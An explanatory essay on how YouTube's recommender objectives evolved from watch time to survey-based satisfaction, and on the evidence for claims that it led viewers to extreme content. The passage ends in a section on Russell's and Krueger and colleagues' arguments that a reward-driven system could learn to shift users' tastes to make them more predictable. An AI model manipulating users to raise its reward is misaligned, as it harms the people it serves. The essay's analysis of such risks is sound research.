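*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016) gives no figures for how much the new networks increased watching on the live site, although Google's engineers relied on live A/B tests for their final decisions. YouTube told Reuters that recommendations accounted for 70 percent of watch time in late 2017, up from 40 percent in early 2014 (*YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users*, Reuters, 2017, also published by Arab News). The new networks may explain some of that growth, but so may other changes to the site over the same years.

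### Viewing that people regret

Another video, C, could have the same 1,000 impressions, 40 clicks and 300 seconds per click as B, even though B's viewers are glad they watched and C's viewers feel afterward that they wasted five minutes. Both videos would score 12.5, and a more accurate network would still not separate them, because 12.5 is the correct answer for both under this formula.

Regret could still affect the rankings if it changed what people did. Someone who felt cheated by C might avoid its channel, and the network would learn from that. But if the same person kept clicking and watching, their data would look the same as a satisfied fan's.

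Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem. They describe each user as having two selves, one impulsive and one deliberate. After each video there is a probability q that the deliberate self would still benefit from another. There is also a probability p that the video appeals to the impulsive self, which starts the next one without thinking. The session ends when the deliberate self has had enough and the impulsive self doesn't intervene. In the basic version, the average number of videos watched works out as

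1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

The first term counts the videos that benefit the viewer, and the second counts the extra ones watched on impulse. Suppose each beneficial video is worth 2 units and every video takes up time worth 1 unit elsewhere. A viewer with q = 0.875 and p = 0.5 watches 8 beneficial videos and 1 extra, for a net gain of 16 − 9 = 7. A viewer with q = 0.8 and p = 0.8 watches 5 beneficial videos and 4 extra, for a net gain of 10 − 9 = 1. Both sessions last nine videos, but the first viewer gains seven times as much.

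If the site then finds videos that raise the second viewer's p to 0.9, the average session grows to 14 videos and the net gain falls to −4. In the model, the deliberate self decides whether to visit, so this viewer now stays away. A company tracking session length would see it rise steadily until the viewer quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. Their model shows that the problem is possible but doesn't measure how common it was on YouTube.

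Jim McFadden of YouTube, whom Covington and colleagues thanked in their paper, told Reuters that he had watched a commencement speech by the writer David Foster Wallace and found it really good, but that "there's nothing really in our data about how much I like this". He feared that too many viewers regarded their evenings of sports highlights, comedy clips and makeup tutorials as wasted time. In January 2017 YouTube began using answers from a large viewer survey in its recommendations.

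The objective that Covington and colleagues describe doesn't account for whether a video is accurate, how extreme it is, or how it affects viewers beyond the time they spend watching. YouTube could still act on these things outside the formula, as it had when it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos. The formula gives extreme videos no special advantage. A conspiracy video rises in the ranking for the same reason a piano lesson does, because the model predicts that people will click on it and keep watching. The formula therefore can't settle the allegation that the recommender led people to extreme content, because that depends on how viewers responded to such videos.

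YouTube now predicts several responses besides watch time. As Zhang, Yuan and colleagues explain in *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (2026), a large model also estimates the chances of a click, a save or a dismissal, and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, uses those estimates to decide what to recommend.

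## What later recommenders optimize

The 2016 score left out what people watched after a suggested video and whether they were glad they had watched it. YouTube's engineers have since changed the recommender to account for both, and now also use a language model to find candidate videos. They have published papers on all of these systems, but none of the papers fully defines what its system rewards.

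### Counting the next few hours

Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, described a new candidate generator, one of many that supplied videos to YouTube's ranking stage. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system chooses actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward in total. The engineers had to define three things:

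- The state is what the system knows about the viewer at a given moment. Here it is a list of numbers, which a neural network updates after each event in the viewer's history.
- An action is a choice of video to recommend, out of millions.
- The reward is a number based on the viewer's response. It is zero if the viewer doesn't click. Otherwise it reflects "different user activities", which Chen and colleagues don't list.

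The system credits each recommendation with the rewards that follow over the next 4 to 10 hours, counting later ones for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a number between zero and one. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, then adjusts the network's weights to make the same choice more likely in that state, with larger adjustments for larger values of R.

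If the reward is only minutes watched and γ is close to one, the documentary in the earlier example is worth about ten and the lesson about fifteen, which reverses their order under the 2016 score. Reinforcement learning therefore brought this part of the recommender closer to the session goal that Meyerson described in 2012. A window of a few hours covers an evening's viewing but is too short to reward the system directly for changing someone's tastes over months.

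It is unclear how much the longer view mattered, because both versions of the generator used the same reward in every live test that Chen and colleagues report. The results show the value of better training methods, not of counting more hours in the reward.

### Why popular videos stay popular

Chen and colleagues' generator learned mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders had shown, because the team had no realistic way to simulate viewers. Programs that learn to play games can instead practice against themselves. The earlier recommenders had shown some videos far more often than others, so the logs were uneven.

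Suppose two videos, A and B, would suit a certain kind of viewer equally well, but earlier recommenders showed A 90 times and B 10 times. Each showing earns the same reward, so A's total reward is nine times B's, and the new generator learns to recommend A nine times as often. The next log will have the same imbalance. If the system shows only the videos with the highest probabilities, B drops out of the log altogether. Logged data can therefore make a popular video more popular even if it is no better than the alternatives.

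The engineers demonstrated the problem with ten imaginary videos, worth from 1 to 10 units of reward. In their log, the worst video accounted for 10 of every 55 showings and the best for only 1. Without a correction, the generator ends up recommending each video in proportion to its reward multiplied by its past exposure. That product is 10 for both the best video (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10), so the generator recommends each about 4.5 percent of the time and favors the mediocre videos.

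The remedy was to multiply each training example by an off-policy weight:

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

The numerator is the probability that the new generator would recommend video a in state s, and the denominator is the probability that the earlier recommenders would have. If the new generator currently gives A and B a probability of 50 percent each, each showing of A counts as 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each showing of B as 0.5/0.1, or 5. The 90 showings of A and the 10 of B each add up to 50. With this correction, the generator in the simulation learned to choose the best video every time.

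The real logs came from many recommenders that hadn't recorded their own probabilities, so the engineers trained a second output of the network to estimate β. They also capped the weight at about 20, because otherwise a few chance views of a rarely shown video could dominate the training. When they raised the cap to about 148, watch time fell by 0.52 percent. But the cap applies mostly to videos that earlier recommenders rarely showed, so it leaves some of the old imbalance in place.

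Popularity feedback preserves whatever earlier recommenders happened to show, regardless of content, so it can keep either an extreme video or the mainstream one that displaces it in circulation.

### Filling a page instead of a single slot

The off-policy weight trains the generator to find the one best video, but YouTube shows several at a time. In another simulation, with two places to fill, the best video was worth 10, the second-best 9, and the other eight 1 each. The generator put nearly all its probability on the best video and barely distinguished the second-best from the rest.

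Chen and colleagues corrected this by asking how likely a video was to appear anywhere in the set. If the system draws K times and a video has probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^K. The rate at which that chance rises with p is

K(1 − p)^(K − 1)

and the engineers multiplied each training update by this number. They used K = 16. A video with p = 0.01 has only a 15 percent chance of appearing, and the multiplier is about 13.8, so a good result raises its probability sharply. At p = 0.2 it already has a 97 percent chance of appearing. The multiplier falls to 0.56, which leaves more room for other good videos. The calculation assumes that a viewer responds to at most one video in the set and that its value doesn't depend on the others.

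YouTube tested the changes one after another on live traffic.

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomly varied recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Off-policy weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K multiplier | +0.85% | −0.16% |

For the first test, the engineers showed 5 percent of users recommendations drawn partly at random, so that the log would include videos the system would not normally recommend. They limited the draw to fairly likely candidates because completely random recommendations would have included inappropriate videos.

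The off-policy weight nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the most frequently recommended videos. Watch time barely changed, so the earlier concentration on a smaller set of videos had apparently added little viewing.

Chen and colleagues took the 0.53 percent rise in videos viewed as a sign that people were enjoying themselves more. But in 2012 YouTube had stopped treating views as a measure of enjoyment. The engineers still emphasized watch time, and they counted the top-K change as an improvement even though views fell.

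### Predicting satisfaction separately

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described the ranking system that ordered the suggestions beside a video. The system predicted engagement (clicks and time spent watching) and satisfaction (responses such as likes, dismissals and ratings). It combined the predictions for each candidate video by "weighted multiplication", using weights that engineers set by hand.

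The exact formula isn't public, but a common version raises each prediction to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Suppose one video has an expected watch time of 12 seconds per impression and a satisfaction score of 0.4, while another has 10 seconds and 0.6. If watch time has a weight of 1 and satisfaction a weight of 0, the first video ranks higher, 12 to 10. If both weights are 1, the second ranks higher, 6.0 to 4.8. The order changes when the satisfaction weight reaches about 0.45. Engineers can't determine the right weight from viewing data, because it depends on how much watch time they are willing to give up for a more satisfied viewer.

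Predicting very different responses with one network can make some of the predictions worse. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided part of the network into "experts", small subnetworks that each prediction could draw on to a different degree. In a live test, a version with eight experts increased time spent on recommended videos by 0.45 percent and survey satisfaction by 3.07 percent. Part of the gain came from the network's larger size, since an ordinary network of the same size raised the two measures by 0.1 and 1.89 percent over the smaller baseline. The experts themselves account for perhaps 0.35 percentage points of the gain in time spent and 1.2 points of the gain in satisfaction.

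The system also corrected for position on the page. People click more often on the first suggestion than the ninth, partly because it suits them better and partly because it comes first. A model that can't separate these two reasons will overrate whatever the previous model ranked at the top, which is another way a video can keep an early lead.

During training, the engineers gave each video's position to a small side network and added that network's output to the main prediction. The side network could then account for clicks due to position, leaving the main network to account for clicks due to the video. When ranking new suggestions, the system treated the position as unknown. This method raised engagement by 0.24 percent, whereas adding position to the main network's inputs lowered it by 0.07 percent.

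Like the reinforcement learning tests, these results compare ways of building a model. They don't show how much satisfaction rose, or how much watch time YouTube gave up, when it first added satisfaction to the ranking.

### Valued watch time

In 2021 YouTube explained how it uses surveys to measure viewer satisfaction. It asks viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and then to explain a high or low rating. Time spent on a video counts as valued watch time only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Most people never answer, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it does get to predict how everyone else would have answered. It checks the predictions against survey answers left out of the training.

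This measure can distinguish videos B and C, which the 2016 score could not. Both had 12 seconds of watch time per impression, but C's viewers regretted watching. If viewers who give four or five stars account for 90 percent of the watch time on B and 20 percent on C, then B gets 10.8 valued seconds per impression and C gets 2.4.

The best published evidence that such ratings add information comes from *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study of more than two million survey answers from an unnamed commercial platform. The platform was probably YouTube, since Wu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, cite the paper for a metric like the one they use on YouTube. People who gave higher ratings had typically watched more of the video, but ratings varied widely even among people who had watched the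 same share. Someone who finishes a video may have loved it or only been waiting for the promised ending.

On the platform Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, only about 2 percent of people who saw a survey answered it, and the system had roughly one answer for every few thousand records of behavior. They added a network to predict the missing ratings and included its predictions in the reward for a generator like Chen's. In live tests, satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased. Likes also rose and dislikes fell, although neither was part of the reward. This suggests that the generator wasn't merely exploiting errors in the predicted ratings.

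Testing the model on survey answers held back from training shows whether it can predict the ratings of people who respond to surveys, but not whether its predictions are right for the other 98 percent, who may differ in ways that their viewing doesn't reveal. Surveys also ask about one video at a time, so they can miss a viewer who gives five stars to each of twenty videos but wishes they had stopped after the third.

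Valued watch time uses survey ratings to exclude time that viewers consider poorly spent, but it still favors longer videos. If viewers watch both bow-tie videos to the end, the one-minute lesson, rated five stars, earns one valued minute, and the ten-minute comedy, rated four stars, earns ten.

In the dispute over extreme content, the main limitation of satisfaction signals is that a satisfied viewer may be misinformed. A person who believes the Earth is flat may sincerely give five stars to a video that says so. YouTube used the same example in 2021 to explain why it sometimes overrules these signals, and since 2019 it has used separate classifiers to demote such videos. Without those classifiers, an accurate satisfaction model would recommend more flat-Earth videos to that person.

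### Learning how to combine the predictions

By 2024 YouTube had replaced its tuned ranking formula with a small neural network. Wu and colleagues trained it to maximize "long-term user satisfaction" while keeping secondary objectives, which they don't name, above set levels. YouTube used it first for the suggestions beside a video, then on the homepage and for Shorts, its short vertical videos.

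If there is only one objective, the network ranks each video by

[p_click / (p_click + p_leave)] × lift

p_click is the probability that the viewer clicks on the video when they reach it in the list, and p_leave is the probability that they leave the list at that point. Suppose 10 percent of viewers click on one video and another 10 percent leave, while 5 percent click on a second video and only 1 percent leave. The bracketed term is 0.5 for the first and 0.83 for the second. If their lifts are equal, the second goes on top even though it gets half as many clicks, because fewer viewers leave before reaching the videos below it.

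Lift addresses the credit problem that arose in 2012. It is the expected future reward if the viewer clicks, minus the expected future reward if the viewer ignores the list. A viewer who ignores the list may still find something good on the homepage. If that viewer can expect 12 units of satisfaction without clicking and 15 after clicking, the video deserves credit for only the 3-unit difference.

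When the engineers removed this subtraction in a test, satisfaction from the suggestions beside videos rose by 0.2 percent, but the site-wide measure fell by 0.46 percent. A team that measured only the suggestions would have judged the change a success, even though the suggestions took viewing away from other parts of YouTube where it would have been more satisfying.

The first version of the network raised long-term satisfaction by 0.21 percent over the old formula. Accounting for people who leave the list added another 0.66 percent. Wu and colleagues also made the balance between objectives more stable. One routine change to the model's design had shifted a secondary objective by about 13 percent, but after their work the same change shifted it by about 1.5 percent. Before their work, engineers trying only to improve the recommender's predictions could apparently also change what it favored.

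### A language model that names videos

PLUM, which He, Goodrow and colleagues introduced in 2025, changed how YouTube finds candidate videos. It trains Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to generate the identifiers of videos a viewer may want.

*IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) explains that a recommender that relies on arbitrary ID numbers has no information about a new item until people interact with it. PLUM instead uses semantic IDs, short sequences of codes derived from a video's content.

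To make an identifier, the system first converts information such as the video's text, images and sound into a list of numbers. It finds the closest match among 2,048 standard lists and records that match as the first code. Then it subtracts the match and looks for the closest match to the remainder among 1,024 other lists, repeating the process with half as many choices each time. Three codes allow about 1.07 billion combinations, and four allow about 275 billion. Videos with similar content tend to share their first codes. The training also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so the identifiers still use the idea behind the 2010 co-visitation score.

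Gemini's original training did not include these codes, so the engineers continue its pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next item in a sequence. Half of the examples are viewing histories, which include how long people watched. The other half link each code sequence to the video's title, description, speech and topics. Afterward, the model can connect the codes with ordinary language.

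The model then trains on videos that people clicked, learning to produce the codes of the chosen video from the viewer's history and current context. A "handcrafted reward signal" determines how often each click appears in the training data, so clicks that YouTube considers good appear more often. He et al. don't publish this reward, but it probably includes both engagement and satisfaction signals, since they used both to choose examples in a related experiment.

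Gemini's original training and the continued pre-training both improved the model's recommendations. With neither, the correct video was among the model's first ten suggestions 19 percent of the time. Gemini's training alone raised this to 23 percent, continued pre-training alone to 27 percent, and the two together to 28 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about YouTube's videos and viewers rather than from Gemini's general knowledge.

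In the live test, He and colleagues added PLUM's candidates to the existing pool. For comparison, they gave the same number of extra places to YouTube's best existing candidate generator, a refined successor to Chen's.

| Change with PLUM | Long videos | Shorts |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged users | +0.07% | +0.28% |
| Click-through rate of the panel | +0.76% | +4.96% |
| Views | +0.80% | +0.39% |
| Satisfaction | +0.06% | +0.39% |

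They give no margins of error, and the gain in satisfaction for long videos is small. The list doesn't include total watch time.

PLUM's own recommendations differed much more from the older generator's. Among long videos, viewers clicked on PLUM's recommendations 1.42 times as often and watched 1.32 times as large a share of each one, but spent only 0.72 times as long per view. The last two figures imply that PLUM's videos were very roughly half as long. Watch time per impression was about the same (1.42 × 0.72 = 1.02). YouTube still put PLUM into production, which suggests that by 2025 a candidate generator didn't need to produce longer views to be worth using.

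PLUM also spread its recommendations more widely. For long videos, 95 percent of its impressions were spread across 2.6 times as many different videos, and for Shorts, more than 13 times as many. That should weaken the popularity feedback that Chen and colleagues found. A wider selection could include more fringe videos as well as more good obscure ones, but He and colleagues don't report which kinds gained.

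### Does YouTube still maximize watch time?

The main stated objective of YouTube's current ranking network is long-term satisfaction, and engineers judge changes by several measures besides minutes watched. "YouTube maximizes watch time" is therefore out of date as a literal description of the recommender, though it was a fair summary of the company's main goal from 2012 to 2016, when Goodrow's team was working toward a billion hours a day.

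The most recent evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who published live results in September 2026. Their method teaches the prediction model how different user responses are related. For example, people may save videos they plan to watch repeatedly but not those they want to see only once. When YouTube used the method for suggestions beside videos, valued watch time across the site rose by 0.08 percent and "low quality impressions" fell by 0.42 percent. When YouTube used it for notifications, valued watch time rose by 0.19 percent while the number of notifications sent fell by 7.2 percent. A company seeking only more attention would have less reason to report these reductions.

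But YouTube still pursues its older goals of getting people to come back often and watch a lot, though it now prefers that they watch videos they would rate highly. Zhang and colleagues also report daily active users and engagement with Shorts as successes, and they describe the probability of a click as the central prediction on the homepage.

How much this differs in practice from maximizing watch time depends on what share of watch time counts as valued, which YouTube hasn't published. If viewers would give four or five stars to 95 percent of what they watch, the two goals will produce nearly the same rankings. If the figure is 60 percent, the rankings could differ a great deal. It would be even more useful to know how often a proposed change raised one measure and lowered the other, and which measure YouTube followed in those cases.

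Outsiders also don't know how the company defines its rewards, what its secondary objectives are, or how much weight each one has. Zhang and colleagues warn that the metrics they report may be proprietary variants of the ones they name. The published papers cover only some of the candidate generators and ranking models, and mostly report changes that worked.

Researchers can test guesses about the objective from outside only to a limited extent. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared YouTube's ordering of suggestions with what people watched next. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, YouTube scored 0.70 at ranking the video a person went on to watch above the others. It scored 0.51 for another suggested video with nearly the same meaning, so similarity of subject can't explain the higher score. The researchers couldn't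 tell what does, and some of the difference may reflect people's habit of clicking on whatever is near the top.

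## The claim that the system led viewers to extreme content

A former engineer, a sociologist, YouTube employees and several journalists alleged, mostly between 2017 and 2019, that the recommender led people to extreme content. Some of them had no inside access to the recommender, and their allegations differed. YouTube's engineers have published results for clicks, minutes watched and survey ratings, but not for how extreme the recommended videos were.

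### Guillaume Chaslot

Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer with a doctorate in computer science, worked on YouTube's recommendations in 2010 and 2011. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* (Chaslot, 2019), he recalled that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. He told the radio station KQED that someone who thinks everybody else is lying will spend all their time on YouTube, and that the algorithm treats this as a great success. On this view, a recommender optimized for watch time will favor videos that turn people against other sources of information.

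Chaslot worked on recommendations before YouTube made watch time its main ranking measure in March 2012, and years before it introduced neural networks. But he says watch time was already the key metric in 2010, according to VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories*. This conflicts with Goodrow's account that the team was still maximizing clicks in 2011. Both may be partly right, because engineers were already tracking session length and long clicks in 2010, and Chaslot could have been trying to increase those while the main ranking was still optimized for clicks.

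Either way, he had no inside access to the later systems. HuffPost's *Man Praises YouTube's Crackdown On Conspiracy Videos He Once Promoted* (2019) reported his February 2019 tweet saying that he had worked on the AI that promoted conspiracy theories "by the *billions*". But his evidence about recommendations from 2016 onward comes from a program he wrote after leaving Google, which collected them from outside.

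Guillaume Chaslot and Google agree that it fired him in 2013 but disagree about why. Google cited his job performance. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* instead says he left because he couldn't convince his colleagues to act, and Hale's *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy* also refers to him "leaving Google in 2013".

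Chaslot told KQED that his manager advised him against building algorithms to get people out of filter bubbles, and that Google fired him shortly after he went ahead anyway. In a tweet that MediaPost's *Google And The Path Of Objective Opinions* describes, he attributed the firing to his attempts to give users more control. The article *An enigmatic algorithm* adds that YouTube had shut down his project because it performed worse on watch time, and that he thinks he asked too many questions. These accounts are compatible, but they all come from Chaslot and don't establish why Google fired him. Knowing the reason wouldn't show whether he was right about the recommender.

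### Zeynep Tufekci's essay

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known version of this claim. She argued it on the radio in March 2017, in WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits* (2017). A year later, *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (Tufekci, 2018) described how she had watched videos of Donald Trump's rallies during the 2016 campaign to check quotations, and YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and soon got left-wing conspiracy theories, including claims that the US government was behind the September 11 attacks. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

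Tufekci blamed Google's advertising business, which earns more the longer people stay, rather than a plot by its engineers. She wrote that the algorithm "seems to have concluded" that people are drawn to content more extreme than what they started with, or to incendiary content in general. These possibilities differ, because a recommender that favors incendiary videos could show everyone the same angry clips without raising the intensity.

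Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific, and Tufekci herself wrote that good data was hard to come by. She published no record of how many recommendations she saw or how many were milder. The jogging example also has a more ordinary explanation. People often start with the most popular videos on a subject and move on to specialized ones, and a recommender trained on their histories will learn that pattern. To someone who starts with mainstream videos, nearly any specialized video will seem further from the mainstream.

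Much of her supporting evidence came through Chaslot. She cited his own data and a Wall Street Journal investigation conducted with his help, so the two findings are not fully independent. She also cited Jonathan Albright, a researcher at Columbia University, who searched for "crisis actor", a term from the conspiracy theory that survivors of school shootings are performers. By following the recommendations, he reached a network of about 9,000 videos promoting that theory and related ones. His result is good evidence that such videos were plentiful and that YouTube linked them together. But because he searched for the conspiracy theory's own term, it is little evidence of what happened to people who weren't looking for the theory.

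### Warnings from YouTube's staff

For an April 2019 Bloomberg report, Mark Bergen talked to more than twenty current and recent YouTube employees. One had wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its hate speech rules. Another had wanted to track such videos in a spreadsheet. Managers gave them the same basic answer, which Bergen summarized as "Don't rock the boat". Five senior people who had left YouTube and Google in the previous two years said privately that they left because YouTube had failed to control extreme and disturbing videos.

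Before he left Google in 2016, the privacy engineer Yonatan Zunger proposed that YouTube add a third tier between the videos it allowed and those it removed. Videos "close to the line" would stay on the site but out of the recommendations. He reasoned that people acting in bad faith quickly learn where a rule's limits are and stay just inside them. The head of YouTube policy received the proposal. YouTube turned it down, but created a similar tier in January 2019.

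Zunger's story is strong evidence that YouTube had a remedy and chose not to use it. It is weaker evidence about the recommender, because Zunger worked on privacy and Bergen doesn't say how often the recommender showed such videos. Paul Covington, who had helped build the 2016 system, knew the recommender closely. When someone at a conference asked him how engineers chose what to optimize, he called it "kind of a product decision" that another division made. He was explaining who set the goal, and he didn't say that it had led anyone to extremism.

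YouTube groups its videos into categories called verticals, such as music or gaming. In the most suggestive story in Bergen's report, an employee created an imaginary vertical in early 2018 for the "alt-right", a loose movement that included white nationalists and supporters of Trump, according to two people familiar with the episode. Its engagement ranked alongside that of music, sports and gaming. If the employee measured this correctly, the audience was enormous, but the ranking doesn't show whether people found the videos through recommendations, subscriptions, searches or links on other sites. A person familiar with YouTube's executive team told Bergen they did not recall seeing the experiment.

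Bergen also found concern at YouTube's parent company about the effects of recommendations. In October 2017 Susan Wojcicki proposed paying uploaders according to how many people watched and for how long, even if their videos carried no ads. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, rejected the plan, partly because he thought it could worsen filter bubbles, according to two people familiar with the exchange. A third person said the plan was too complicated. A filter bubble gives people more of what they already believe, which can happen without any move toward extremes.

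### Caleb Cain and "Reinforce"

*The Making of a YouTube Radical*, a 2019 New York Times article by Kevin Roose, told the story of Caleb Cain, a liberal who had dropped out of community college and was broke and depressed. Roose traced Cain's move to the right to late 2014, when YouTube recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a Canadian host who mixed advice on dating and jobs with attacks on feminism. Over the next two years Cain watched dozens of clips by right-wing hosts. In 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than twice as many as in 2015, many of them while packing boxes in a warehouse. After the election he began watching videos by open white nationalists, though he says he never accepted Holocaust denial or the idea of a white ethnostate.

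In 2018, left-wing videos in the same combative style began to appear in Cain's recommendations. He watched one, a debate on immigration, to cheer for the far-right activist Lauren Southern, and reluctantly decided that her liberal opponent had won. More videos by left-wing hosts followed, and by 2019 he was making his own to argue against the far right.

Cain gave Roose his YouTube history, with more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, so the story is based on much more than memory. But the history began in 2015, a few months after the recommendation that supposedly started his shift to the right. It also omits videos that YouTube recommended but he didn't watch. Without them, nobody can tell whether the recommendations were more extreme than his choices or whether he kept picking the most extreme ones. The case shows convincingly that someone's politics can move far to the right over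 two years of heavy watching, and then move back. It can't show how common this is, or what Cain would have watched if YouTube hadn't recommended anything.

Roose connected the case to the reinforcement learning system described earlier, which he called Reinforce and described as "a kind of long-term addiction machine". He had found a talk about it with fewer than a thousand views and asked experts to explain it to him, according to WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019). In the talk, given in February 2019, the Google researcher Minmin Chen called the system YouTube's most successful launch in two years and credited it with raising views across the site by nearly 1 percent. She said "we can really lead the users toward a different state", as opposed to recommending familiar content.

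"State" is also a technical term in reinforcement learning, so the remark may not be the admission it sounds like. Chen was contrasting new material with familiar material, and she probably meant that the system could broaden what people watched. A YouTube spokesman confirmed to Roose that the company used reinforcement learning and said the purpose was to correct a bias toward popular videos, as Chen's published paper also explains. He disputed that the technique was the most successful change in two years.

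Reinforce came too late to explain Cain's move to the right. Roose considered Cain's transformation complete by election night in November 2016, and YouTube introduced Reinforce after early 2017 if it was the best launch of the previous two years. The Molyneux recommendation came in late 2014, before the neural networks of 2015. If Reinforce affected Cain at all, it may have done so in 2018, when the left-wing videos arrived.

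Several current and former employees gave Roose a different criticism of the 2015 neural networks. They said the system put people into narrow niches by recommending videos similar to ones they had already watched, until they got bored. This resembles Pichai's worry about filter bubbles, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the system constantly recommended more and more extreme videos.

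### How YouTube replied

In a March 2019 interview with the Times, summarized by TheWrap, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's head of product, called it "purely a myth" that YouTube deliberately promoted radical videos. He said extreme content didn't produce more watch time than other kinds, and the watch time it did produce earned little because many advertisers avoided it. He added that some recommendations might seem more extreme than the current video, but others were less extreme.

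The point about advertisers is a reasonable answer to the charge that YouTube deliberately promoted extreme videos, but critics such as Tufekci had not made that charge. It also doesn't rule out that the recommender promoted them, because the score that Google's engineers described in 2016 counted seconds watched whether or not a video carried ads.

YouTube officials told Roose that in internal tests, the system on average recommended more moderate videos to people who had just watched an extreme one. This would be important evidence, but the officials refused to share the data or give examples. An average could also hide a minority of viewers who were led to more extreme videos. If nine people in ten get milder recommendations and the tenth gets more extreme ones, the average may well be moderate.

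Google dismissed Chaslot's project too. It told The Next Web that it could not reproduce his results, and a spokesperson said at a conference that people engaged more with quality content (The Next Web's *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019)). Chaslot answered that Google could resolve any discrepancy by publishing what it recommended. On engagement, he was inclined instead to believe Mark Zuckerberg, who had acknowledged that Facebook users engaged more with content that came close to breaking the site's rules. YouTube also replied to Chaslot more generally, telling KQED that its system had changed since he left and now gave more weight to satisfaction.

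Mohan, now YouTube's chief executive, was still making a version of the argument in March 2026, when he told The New York Times in The Interview's *What Is YouTube Doing to Us?* (2026) that the best way to think about the algorithm is to replace the word with "audience". This is a fair description of how the models learn, since they train on what viewers do. Tufekci had anticipated this answer in 2018, when she compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary and fatty food. The customers' tastes adjust, and when the managers are confronted, they say they are only giving customers what they want. The disagreement is about whether recommendations only reveal people's tastes or also help to form them.

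### Five claims inside one

To say that YouTube's recommender radicalized people is to make at least five claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

1. Extreme videos hold a viewer's attention longer than the other videos YouTube could show that person.
2. The ranking model learns this from viewing records.
3. The recommender therefore shows extreme videos to people who have not looked for them.
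4. Watching one brings recommendations for others that are more extreme still.
5. Watching them changes what people believe or how they act.

Mohan denied that extreme videos hold attention better, and critics cited the engagement figures for the alt-right vertical against him. But neither a site-wide average nor a total shows whether a personalized ranker would favor extreme videos for some viewers. For example, a conspiracy video might get 2 seconds of watch time per impression from 950 people out of 1,000, who mostly ignore it, and 60 seconds from the other 50. Its average would be 4.9 seconds, compared with 10 for a cooking video that gets 10 seconds from everyone. Mohan could truthfully say that the conspiracy video does worse, but a personalized ranker would correctly put it first for the 50 people it fascinates.

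The ranker can lead viewers to extreme content without measuring how extreme a video is, because it can find the audience for conspiracy videos the same way it finds a band's fans. The critics have a strong case on this point if the difference in watch time exists. YouTube could still prevent this by using a separate system to demote the videos, as Zunger proposed.

It is harder to establish who the 50 people are. If they had already watched and searched for conspiracy videos, the recommender gave them more of what they had looked for. That may be harmful, but it is different from recommending Holocaust denial to someone who wanted a Trump speech. The stronger allegation is true only if the model either predicts an interest the viewer has never expressed or makes a wrong prediction. Tufekci's experience would be an example if nothing else in her history explained it.

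Frequent unwanted recommendations don't necessarily form a rabbit hole. YouTube might recommend one Infowars video a day to someone for a year without the videos becoming more extreme. Someone who searches for a white nationalist channel, however, could get steadily more extreme recommendations, even though their own search started the process. Researchers who count only how often extreme videos appear will miss this escalation, and those who start from an extreme video can't measure how people first reach such videos.

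Beliefs are even harder to infer from viewing. People watch videos they disagree with, as Cain did when he watched the immigration debate hoping the liberal would lose. Flat-earth believers have credited YouTube with converting them, and Roose cites an analysis by the investigative site Bellingcat in which members of far-right chat rooms named YouTube most often as the cause of their conversion. These statements deserve some weight, since people know things about their own history that viewing logs don't contain. But a convert may have reached the videos through a friend's link rather than a recommendation, and would still name YouTube.

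### Whether a recommender can gain by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested that a recommender might change people's tastes, not just respond to them as the argument so far has assumed. A system rewarded for clicks can learn what a person likes, or it can change the person so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable. If so, a system could get more clicks by moving people toward the extremes, even though it has no concept of politics and nobody intended the result. His argument doesn't depend on extreme videos being more gripping for the average viewer.

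The claim depends on how far ahead the system is rewarded. The 2016 score estimated the watch time from a single impression, so training gave the ranker no credit for making the same person watch more next month. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that a system rewarded only for short-term results can start pursuing longer-term ones when engineers add a second process that selects among versions of it.

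Their simplest test was a game that a program plays against its own previous move. The reward in each round depends on both moves:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

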